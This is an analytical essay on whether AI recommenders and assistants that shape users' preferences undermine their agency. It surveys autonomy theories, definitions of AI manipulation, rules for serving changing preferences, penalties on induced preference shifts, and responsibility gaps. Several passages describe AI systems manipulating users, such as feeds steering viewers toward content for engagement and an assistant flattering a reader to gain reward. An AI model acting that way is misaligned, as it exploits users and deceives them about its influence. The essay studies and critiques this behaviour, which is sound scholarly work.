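Even before AI, nobody's preferences were entirely self-made. Parents teach children what to laugh at, friends pass on their taste in music, and advertisers try to influence what everyone wants. Brown (2025) points out in *Recommended Selves* that people choose careers, restaurants and even partners on other people's recommendation, and that this seems sensible. The philosopher John Christman starts *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by accepting that "no person is self-made". Cornelius Castoriadis, quoted by Cavalli in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, calls the idea that an autonomous person would be free of all outside influence "a philosophical fantasy".

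A feed can give someone a new taste, but so can a friend, so influence alone is no reason to object to a machine. Some kinds of influence must still damage agency more than others, since few people would treat a teacher and a brainwasher alike. Agency is a person's capacity to form aims and act on them for reasons of their own.

Philosophers usually discuss this as a question of autonomy. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide autonomy into competence, which covers skills such as planning and self-control, and authenticity, which means that a person's motives and values are their own. Someone who can no longer find their way without an app has lost some competence. Authenticity is harder to define, because if all values have outside causes, having an outside cause can't be what makes a value inauthentic.

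### Two satisfied people

Jonas, a hypothetical viewer, used to hate prank videos in which someone humiliates a stranger, and once pressed a button to stop seeing them. Months later his feed began to include milder ones, which he watched late at night, and then harsher ones. After a year he watches them for an hour most evenings and thinks he used to be a prig.

Amina disliked statistics and took it only because her degree required it. Her software tutor gave her problems she could just about solve, praised her and counted how many days in a row she had practised. After a year, she was reading proofs for pleasure and wanted to become a statistician.

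Most people would worry about Jonas and be glad for Amina. A good test of agency should either explain that difference or give them a reason to change their minds.

### Endorsing the preference now

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test based only on a person's present desires. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wishing not to crave one. An unwilling addict acts on a craving he doesn't want to have, so he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in Rostbøll). A willing addict is glad of his craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded.

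The test identifies a real problem with feeds. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their screen time that they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Overall, the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently want to spend less time on their phones than they do.

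Jonas is not one of them. In the second month, when he felt ashamed of watching the pranks, he would have failed Frankfurt's test. He passes now because a year of watching them has worn away his shame, so the influence itself produced the endorsement. Amina would also have failed early on and passes now, so the test doesn't distinguish her case from his.

It also relies on people knowing where their preferences come from. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which people chose the face they found more attractive and were then given one they hadn't chosen. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had picked it. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, Jonas's defence of his videos is weak evidence about where his taste came from.

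### Accepting how the preference arose

Christman therefore looks at the preference's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a desire to be autonomous. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, the lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

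If Jonas could have foreseen the whole process when he pressed the button, he would have refused it. But the process took a year and required little of him at any one time. Each month, he might have accepted the changes the next month would bring. Whether he "would have resisted" depends on whether he considers the year as a whole or one month at a time, and Christman's conditions don't specify which is right. Whether those conditions are met also depends on what counts as inhibiting reflection. Autoplay at midnight probably does, but Jonas had all the next day to think.

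Amina's case is no clearer, because she did resist. She resented the compulsory course and found the streak counter childish. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that someone might similarly love playing the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who made it possible. He also admits that irrelevant accidents can decide what a person would have done. Amina, for example, would have quit on a bad evening but not on a good one.

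Christman's later work, which Quante (2012) assesses in *Autonomous by default*, makes autonomy depend instead on whether people would feel alienated from a desire if they reflected on its history. Amina would not, so this version gives the expected answer for her. But Jonas might also feel no alienation after reading the full log of his year, and open the app again. Christman had already noted that conditioning can be strong enough to persist after a person discovers its source.

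Mele's own later account relies less on anyone's judgment. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two women with identical values. One developed hers over a lifetime, while brainwashers installed the other's overnight. Both fully endorse their values, but the second woman acquired hers through a process that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life.

This comes closer to explaining the difference between Jonas and Amina. She came to love statistics largely by working at problems, where she could see for herself whether an argument held, while his taste seems to have grown largely from repetition. *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, an essay by the Cosmos Institute, argues that people keep the ability to deliberate only by practising it, which is a related reason to favour Amina's tutor, since it made her practise. But praise and streak counters also partly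 bypass judgement, and Jonas presumably thought some of the pranks were funny. Bypassing comes in degrees, and nobody knows how to measure it in either of them.

Buijsman and colleagues add that a person must at least be able to become aware that her values have shifted, or she can't judge whether the shift fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant was biased for or against social media. People's opinions moved towards the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. The people who didn't notice may fail the awareness condition, although a warning could have made them aware. Jonas easily meets the condition because he remembers pressing the button.

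### Liking what is available

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), studied people who stop wanting what they can't have. His title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. It forms without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with less. He proposed testing for it by making the option available again. If the preference then reverses, it was only an adjustment to circumstances, because a preference learned from experience should stay.

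The pranks replaced long documentaries in Jonas's feed. If he went back to the documentaries as soon as they reappeared, his contentment with the pranks was probably like the fox's. Amina did not have the option of dropping her statistics course, and she may have come to love the subject because of that. A year in which she was free to study anything would help to show whether that was why.

This test measures behaviour, whereas Frankfurt's and Christman's depend on what people say about themselves. But it works best on shallow changes. If the feed changed Jonas so thoroughly that documentaries now bore him, he will keep watching pranks even when documentaries return, and his taste will look like something he learned.

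### Having a say

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have long charged the ideal of autonomy with overlooking people's dependence on one another. Theories of relational autonomy try to account for this dependence. According to *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, the feminist philosophers in Mackenzie and Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* want to protect personal choice while treating people as bound by their bodies, society and history. A familiar case in this literature is the housewife who sincerely wants to defer to her husband. She endorses this preference and might accept how it arose.

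Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two versions of relational autonomy. On the causal version, relationships and surroundings help or hinder people in developing and using their autonomy. For Jonas, that raises practical questions, such as whether he has friends who would tell him the pranks are cruel. On the constitutive version, a person's social standing is part of what autonomy is. Jonas can't see or change what his feed is rewarded for, so on this version he may not govern himself in this part of his life, however happy he is.

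The great advantage of the constitutive version is that no amount of influence on Jonas's mind can change the verdict. But it applies just as well to Amina, who chose neither the course nor the tutor's methods, and to almost everyone who has ever been a pupil. It also means telling a contented adult that he isn't running his own life. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied, so consent alone doesn't prove autonomy. That's right, but her satisfaction doesn't prove that she has lost her autonomy either.

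### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Whether influence undermines a person's agency may depend on how the influencer acts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Brown retells an example from their earlier work, a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people felt stressed, useless or like failures. An advertiser could target those moments. Susser and colleagues consider the damage to autonomy a deeper harm than any lost money. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that experiments would be needed to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

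Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the idea into four parts:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would raise the system's reward.
- **Intent:** the system influences the person systematically, in a way that serves its objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off otherwise.

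Intent is the difficult criterion to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues quote a version of Susser and colleagues' definition that requires manipulation to be intentional. Nobody at the company decided to make Jonas enjoy humiliation, so on a strict reading nobody manipulated him. The philosopher Baron, whom they also cite, requires less of a human manipulator, who must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it but needn't know that the result is manipulation. A company that pursues watch time without checking how its feed increases it could fit that description.

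Carroll and colleagues offer a third possibility, defining intent by behaviour. Under this definition, a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this neither implies that the system has a mind nor excuses its designers. One way to check for intent is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence.

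The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated would probably meet this standard, since it showed opposing political posts mainly to users whom those posts could change. A model that engineers only refit to last month's viewing would probably not meet it, even if it changed viewers just as much. In this limited sense, a system without a mind can manipulate. That justifies redesigning the system, but whether anyone is to blame for what it did is a separate question.

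The other parts of the definition don't clearly separate Jonas's case from Amina's. Her tutor also hid its methods and used a weakness, her dislike of breaking a streak. Whether Jonas was harmed depends partly on whether we judge by his old values or his new ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of making organ donation the default, which greatly increases registrations because people rarely change defaults. This may do good, but some would still call it harmful because it bypasses people's deliberation.

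*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition distinguishes the two cases better. Amina knew that the tutor was supposed to make her good at statistics. Jonas may know in general that apps are designed to take up his time, but he was never told that the milder pranks might lead him to the harsher ones. If the tutor's maker actually rewarded it for daily visits, Amina's case would be more like Jonas's.

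Suppose instead that the feed changed Jonas by accident, with no incentive or plan. Aboodi (2025) argues that unnoticed changes in values may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but not otherwise. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, reply that alienation from one's own identity is bad in itself. Aboodi also says that concern with authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated and rich societies. Buijsman and colleagues had worried especially about people elsewhere, since language models' outputs tend to reflect American values. Even if Aboodi is right about authenticity, those people may have grounds for complaint. A community that values tradition above self-expression can still object to foreign software changing what its children care about.

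### Feeds that help people understand themselves

Brown argues that recommender systems both harm and help authenticity, because authenticity has more than one dimension. One dimension, which comes from Frankfurt, is agreement between what people want and what they want to want. Feeds work against this because they learn from clicks and watch time, which are a poor guide to what people want to want.

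The other dimension is self-understanding, which a feed can help with. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations gave her a reason to ask who she was, but she answered the question herself. Friends can prompt such questions too, but they see only what people show them.

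A feed can also mislead people about themselves. In an example Brown invents, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the part of London she lives in. She wrongly concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her relatives. Brown proposes that systems explain what "users like you" means. He also recognizes that giving people complete control could backfire, because House would probably never have asked for that playlist.

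This shows that influence from a feed can improve a person's agency, though a few stories can't show how often it does. It also suggests that Jonas's year lacked the sort of prompt that House got by chance, such as a message saying that he now watched mostly videos of a kind he had once blocked.

### Being able to turn back

The researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging the process by which a person's values change instead of the result. Her sequence of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third keeps getting jazz videos from a recommender system.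 All three end up with the same harmless taste, so any objection must be to how they acquired it.

In Ammann's view, legitimacy depends largely on how much people determine the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She places the third listener between the other two. He could have stopped, but he never set out to change, and the platform may have made stopping harder.

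This avoids much of the trouble with endorsement, because it concerns the person's power during the change and not her opinion afterwards. It can also be partly checked, since an auditor could find out whether the "not interested" button has any lasting effect, which in Jonas's case it evidently didn't. Amina could have asked her tutor for harder problems or turned off the streak counter, if its makers allowed that, but she couldn't leave the course without giving up her degree.

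Ammann calls the account preliminary, and a change's legitimacy can't depend only on whether the person can reverse it. Parents can't reverse having a child, and parenthood changes many people's values in ways they couldn't have foreseen, yet few would call those changes illegitimate. Her other warning matters as much for design, because a system that only served people's existing tastes might have kept Amina away from statistics for life.

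### What is different about a learning system

Much of this could apply to a persuasive uncle. Learning systems differ from him in several respects, mostly by degree.

Learning systems tailor what they do to each person. Uncles do this too, often better, but only for a few people. Learning systems can also change fast. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers can make changes in days that might take an organisation months, while people's skills, laws and customs take weeks to years to catch up. Faster change leaves people less time to notice it and turn back, though slow change can also be hard to notice, as it was during Jonas's year.

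Someone other than the user also sets a feed's objective. The same is true of advertisements, and of a father who wants his child to become a doctor. But most parents' aims include the child's good and can change as the child grows up, while a feed's reward stays the same until the company changes it.

The biggest difference is whether the person being shaped can dispute the aim. A daughter can tell her father that she would hate medicine, and he may come to agree. When Jonas presses "not interested", he gives the system more data for predicting what will keep him watching. He can't dispute whether it should try to keep him watching at all. A chat assistant will discuss such an objection, but the discussion doesn't change how its makers reward it. Viewers can't argue with advertisements either, but advertisements don't adjust to a viewer's hesitation. Learning systems are unusual in responding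 so closely to people's behaviour while giving them so little say over the aim. This is a matter of degree, since companies could give users a say and many human institutions don't.

Leaving people free to refuse may not be enough to protect their agency. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's case for "Choice Engines", AI systems that would correct a person's biases with personalised nudges but never remove the freedom to choose otherwise. The essay raises the concern that these nudges would be effective. If a nudge nearly always succeeds, people remain free to refuse it but hardly ever do.

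*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an alternative based on Socrates. It contrasts rhetoric, which changes people's views for practical ends without regard to truth, with philosophical inquiry, which it considers the only general model for changing a person's view while leaving it their own. The best tutors already teach partly by asking questions. If something asked Jonas what he finds funny about a stranger's embarrassment, he might give up the videos or defend them, but he would have to find his own reason.

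## Which of a person's changing preferences should a system serve?

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, while ordering would ignore an instruction she gave for this very situation.

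Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that the system's actions could bring about. To check this, they have each version score every step from start to finish, including the steps at which the person would be a different version of herself. If one policy gets the highest total from every version, the system can follow it. No policy does for Alice's two versions. More data about her wouldn't help, since she has told the assistant plainly what each version wants.

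Philosophers use tests of autonomy to judge changes in a person's preferences. A designer also needs a rule for what the system should do while those preferences are changing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules.

### Eight rules and a reluctant poet

One of their test cases is Derek, adapted from a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to write. But once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. If the assistant stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns.

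The table shows what an assistant would do for Derek under each rule. It also shows what an AI trainer would do for Diana, who doesn't want nudges to exercise while she is tired but welcomes them once she has some energy.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Tired Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The person at each step | Nudge her, if more than two steps count | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Nudge her | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
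| Initial | The person at the start | Leave her alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-course | The person as she would have developed without the system | Leave her alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |
| Short-sighted | The person now, for the next step only | Leave her alone | Encourage him |
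| Privileged | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous | Every version | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |

The present rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. It protects Derek, whose misery as a poet counts in full. But a system that follows it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the rule can go wrong even when it is clear what the person wants. Suppose a demanding reader gives honest answers 5 points and flattery 4. Flattery makes him permanently easy-going, and he then gives honesty 9 and flattery 8. Both versions of him prefer honesty. Two honest answers earn 5 + 5 = 10 points, but flattery followed by honesty earns 4 + 9 = 13, so a system that follows the present rule flatters him first.

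The final rule uses the person's last preferences because people often judge things better in hindsight. But the system helps determine what those preferences will be. Under this rule, it would convert Bob even if it had only one step in which to act. With Derek, the best policy is to encourage him to write until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that his ambition returns in time for the final judgment. He is then delighted with all the poetry he wrote while he was unhappier. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to training on human feedback, where raters judge finished answers and flattery can win them over before they do.

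One problem with the initial rule is lock-in. A system that seems to gain nothing by changing people's preferences can still have an incentive to keep those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player of the cooking game *Overcooked* who cares about her score and about delivering finished soups, but who would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot partner that serves her initial preferences has an incentive to keep her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would earn her points.

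Derek's case shows that the initial rule can also change people. Only the ambitious Derek's scores count, and he wants to be a poet, so the assistant keeps encouraging him to write. He comes to hate writing but has to keep doing it for an ambition he no longer has. The rule puts no limit on how miserable he may become, because his later scores don't count. A defender could answer that Derek never expected poetry to make him happy and got what he asked for, which would be a fair reply about a hard year or two, but not about unlimited misery.

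The natural-course rule uses the inaction baseline, so it allows for ordinary growing up. It doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone. It also fails the trusting reader who prefers clickbait. She would have stayed trusting if left with ordinary news, so the rule uses the scores she gives when trusting, which are higher for clickbait.

The constrained rule avoids all these results by permitting only policies that let a person's preferences develop as they would have anyway. From these, the system picks the one that best satisfies her preferences at each step. The drawback is that Diana stays on the sofa, and a tutor couldn't bring a student like Amina to love statistics. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system does nothing unusual.

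The short-sighted rule removes the reward for slow influence, but not for quick influence such as clickbait. It makes Derek a poet because he is ambitious when he scores the next step.

Designers could instead privilege one version of the person, perhaps the one who is calm and well informed. If they pick the energetic Diana and the Bob who dreads conspiracy theories, both cases turn out as most people would hope. But tired Diana may have a good reason for wanting to be left in peace, and someone has to decide to disregard that preference. It may also be impossible to consult a fully informed and impartial version of her. Picking the ambitious Derek again produces the unhappy poet, so privileging a version of a person doesn't ensure that it lasts.

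Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person scores it at least as high as the system doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. In the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana, the system does nothing.

A policy can also have unanimous approval and still be doubtful. In another of their examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He wants to drink two, drinks one, and scores his situation at −1. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy passes, although the anxious Charlie scores his new situation at −5.

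Apart from the privileged rule, only the present rule nudges Diana and leaves Derek alone, but it fails Bob. A more sophisticated formula can't fix this, because any rule based only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. One could reply that the numbers omit relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that designers could ever write down everything relevant for a system that affects people's hobbies, travel and politics at once. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

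### Taking away the reward for changing people

Some designers have tried to keep systems from benefiting from the preference changes they cause, without settling which version of a person is right. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences from her history, and training adjusts it until those estimates fit her next choice. They can then test a new recommender on simulated users. The network predicts a user's choice, adds it to her history, and uses the updated history to estimate her preferences again.

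They next need a standard for which changes are acceptable. They use two reference points that they consider fairly safe. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, which is their rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, every item she chooses earns the sum of three scores:

score from her as she is + score from her as she was + score from her as random items would have left her

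This approach combines the present, initial and natural-course rules. The researchers describe it as a hedge, since none of the three alone captures the value of a change in preferences.

Without the two extra scores, a recommender trained over a long horizon scored 7.49 on engagement. The same items would have scored −0.08 with users as they were at the start and −1.09 with users after a random feed. When training included the extra scores, engagement fell to 5.28 and the other two figures rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30%, which the paper calls slight, and ended up below the 5.71 of a short-sighted recommender trained without the extra scores. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily. The rise in the other two figures shows that training achieved what it rewarded, but not that anyone was better off.

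The researchers simulated all the users, in an environment set up so that long-horizon training would lead to manipulation. They also tested what happens when a company has to rely on its learned model of users, as a real company would. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it put the total score of the unpenalised system, the one most in need of catching, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The random feed is also a weak standard, because Marta would probably stop opening her app if it offered her random videos every night.

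*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting a person's preferences change but not counting any reward that comes through the change. It calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and deliberate action can easily harm it, as with political beliefs. Designers score an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would after some default action.

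In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates as though the person would still be standing there whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no incentive to cause them.

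For Marta's feed, the delicate part is her tastes. A clip that introduces the racers would get credit only for the viewing it would bring if she hadn't become a fan. If a friend then got her interested in racing, the feed could start from her new tastes and show her races. It would do the same if its own clips had accidentally made her a fan.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as open to influence. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary population-based training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted because even random recommendations changed the simulated users somewhat.

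The method is therefore safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example of how it could fail, the articles that a user finds most interesting today might also radicalise him, and a system with no incentive to radicalise him would still show him those articles. Designers would also need a causal map of how preferences form, and beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects the method relies on. Nor does the method resolve Derek's case. Carroll and colleagues class it with the natural-course rule, and an assistant that calculates as though his ambition will never fade has a strong incentive to make him a poet.

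### A module that sends people away

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, keep the reward for engagement and add an opposing one. Their recommender has two modules. PutIn gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. PutOut gains a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long. In the paired version, feedback to either module can update both.

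The simulated users act partly from habit and partly from planning. A user values each action at

β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

so a user with a low β mostly does what has paid off before, even when it harms her later. A short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long sessions have unpleasant after-effects. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

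When both modules optimized for engagement, most users who found the content highly addictive ended up overusing it, while users who didn't gradually left. Replacing one of the modules with PutOut reduced overuse, but many users eventually left, which a company would be unlikely to accept. Slowing PutIn's learning helped, and paired training made moderate use more stable. Livella and colleagues give no rates for these outcomes, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

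This design follows a privileged rule, because its makers decided in advance that moderate use is healthy. Many people would agree, judging by how many set limits on their own screen time when researchers let them. But a setting that each user could adjust would rely less on the designers' judgement.

None of the tests of these three designs involved real people. In the closest experiment that did, Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter posts by what readers said they wanted, but they measured reactions to single posts, not changes in preference.

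### What do preferences have to do with welfare?

Most of this work assumes that satisfying the preferences a recommender estimates makes people better off. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as estimating what users prefer and then finding items that are good for them, which justifies the technology only if that assumption holds. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) object in *Like It or Not* that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories which behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

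The objection also applies to attempts to protect people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges that it uses "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's behaviour at the moment, and that these are poorly suited to representing what she wants in the long term. If Marta was tired and bored on her first evening, a penalty on shifting her preferences would protect the tastes she had in that mood.

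A company could reply that it sells entertainment and makes no claim about anyone's welfare. It would then have to stop citing engagement as evidence that it serves its users. But designers don't need a complete theory of welfare for every decision. If a man wants to sleep and can't stop scrolling, almost any account of welfare will favour letting him go to bed. The lack of a complete theory matters most in cases like Derek's, where happiness and ambition conflict.

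Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences form instead of choosing a set of them to satisfy. They complain that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, since doing nothing always passes its test. In their view, influence is unavoidable and people have several layers of preference at once: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are, and general values. A system could pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits:

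- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a craving that undermines a long-term plan.
- Looking back, the person should not much regret how things went.
- Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where some baseline would have taken them.
- Her factual errors should not get worse.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

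The limit on regret has the same weakness as the final rule. Jonas, who came to enjoy videos of strangers being humiliated, has no regrets, so the limit on distance would have to rule out his change. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline at each step, and require the sum of these gaps to stay below a fixed budget. A lasting change adds to the total at every step, so Amina's love of statistics would use up more of the budget than a brief craze of the same size. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be what a human tutor would have done. That baseline would allow Amina's change, but only because someone has already decided that tutors are a good influence.

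Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure the layers, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone who is already heading towards addiction. Their proposal makes the choices designers face more explicit, but designers still have to make them.

### One developer's practical answer

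Companies have to decide how their assistants should behave without waiting for a theory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganised version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with guidance that now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

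According to the October announcement, the other values rest on faithfulness. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within fixed limits the company sets and under human oversight. The models should normally take a person's instructions as the best sign of what she values. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover.

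An instruction is then strong evidence of what someone values, but the two can differ. This approach is closer to what Khosrowi and Beck ask for than a feed that treats every click as a preference, though it isn't a theory of welfare. It also describes only what OpenAI intends, and training can produce something else, as it did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Alice gave two clear instructions, so the principle doesn't settle her case by itself. Respect for her agency doesn't settle it either, because adults can change their minds about dinner but can also ask for help resisting a temptation they foresee. An assistant could remind Alice of her earlier request and ask whether it still stands. She would then decide as she is now, with her earlier reasons in mind. But if she had asked the assistant never to give in, even asking the question would go against that request.

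## Who is responsible when person and system have shaped each other?

A system can harm a person by serving the wrong one of their changing preferences, and the person often contributes to the harm. Tomas, an invented viewer, opened a video app in January to learn how to invest his savings. He searched for day trading, the buying and selling of shares within hours, and watched several clips. The app showed him more, including some about trading with borrowed money. In March he pressed a button to ask for more like those. By June he was trading with borrowed money every evening, and by September he had lost €9,000.

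Calling someone responsible for this loss can mean four things. It can mean they caused it, so that without them it wouldn't have happened or would have been less likely. Tomas, the app, the people who made the clips and the broker who lent the money may all be causes. It can mean they are to blame, because they did wrong and have no excuse. It can mean they are liable, so that a court can make them pay. Or it can mean they have a duty to repair the harm or prevent the next one.

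Someone is often responsible in one sense but not in another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but isn't to blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless mistake. If the company behind the app learns in October that its feed has been drawing beginners into borrowing, it ought to change the feed, even if nobody could have known earlier. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) similarly separates accountability, which looks back at what someone did, from responsibility, which looks forward to what someone should do.

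### Control and knowledge inside a loop

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually excused people from blame if they had no control over what happened or couldn't have known what they were doing. Both conditions are hard to apply in a feedback loop.

Tomas and the company each controlled only part of what happened. Tomas made every tap and trade himself, but he didn't control how a tap in January would change his feed in June. The company chose watch time as the reward, but its model selected the clips about borrowing because viewers like Tomas kept watching them.

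The knowledge that responsibility requires is even harder to establish. The engineers know the reward and the code, but what the model shows next month depends partly on what viewers do this month. Tomas knows that his interest grew but can't tell how much of the growth came from the feed. The company's logs may not help, because once a loop has settled, the same logs can fit a feed that has no influence as well as they fit one that has a lot.

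Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though. A drunk driver may be unable to see the cyclist he hits, but most people still blame him for getting into the car. The company, unlike Tomas, could have given a random group of viewers an unpersonalised feed and compared their habits with everyone else's. If it never checked, its ignorance was partly its own doing.

### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

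The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People used to hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns in use, and Matthias argued that nobody can predict it well enough to deserve the blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which someone seems answerable for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

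The argument is stronger for particular outcomes than for kinds of outcome. Nobody at the company could have foreseen Tomas's case, but the owner of an aggressive dog can't foresee which stranger it will bite either, and that doesn't excuse letting it loose. Russell warned in 2019 that a reward for clicks could lead a system to change its users, so a company that adopted such a reward later can hardly claim that this kind of outcome was unforeseeable.

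Responsibility can also be unclear when no machine is involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. At Tomas's video company, one team picks the reward, another builds the model, a third designs the notifications, and an executive sets the growth target. Together they may know enough to foresee the harm, even though no single employee does. Thompson wanted to judge each person's own contribution and excuses, rather than blame whoever is at the top for everything or blame the organisation as a whole. That requires records of who decided what.

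Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over at short notice. Elish wrote about operators, but users can end up in the same position. Tomas, for example, was the last human to act before the money disappeared. Unlike a pilot, who doesn't choose when the autopilot disconnects, he chose to trade and hoped to profit.

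*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for preventing gaps in responsibility. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. A feed would therefore not be ready for release until such a person understands how a reward for watch time can intensify an interest.

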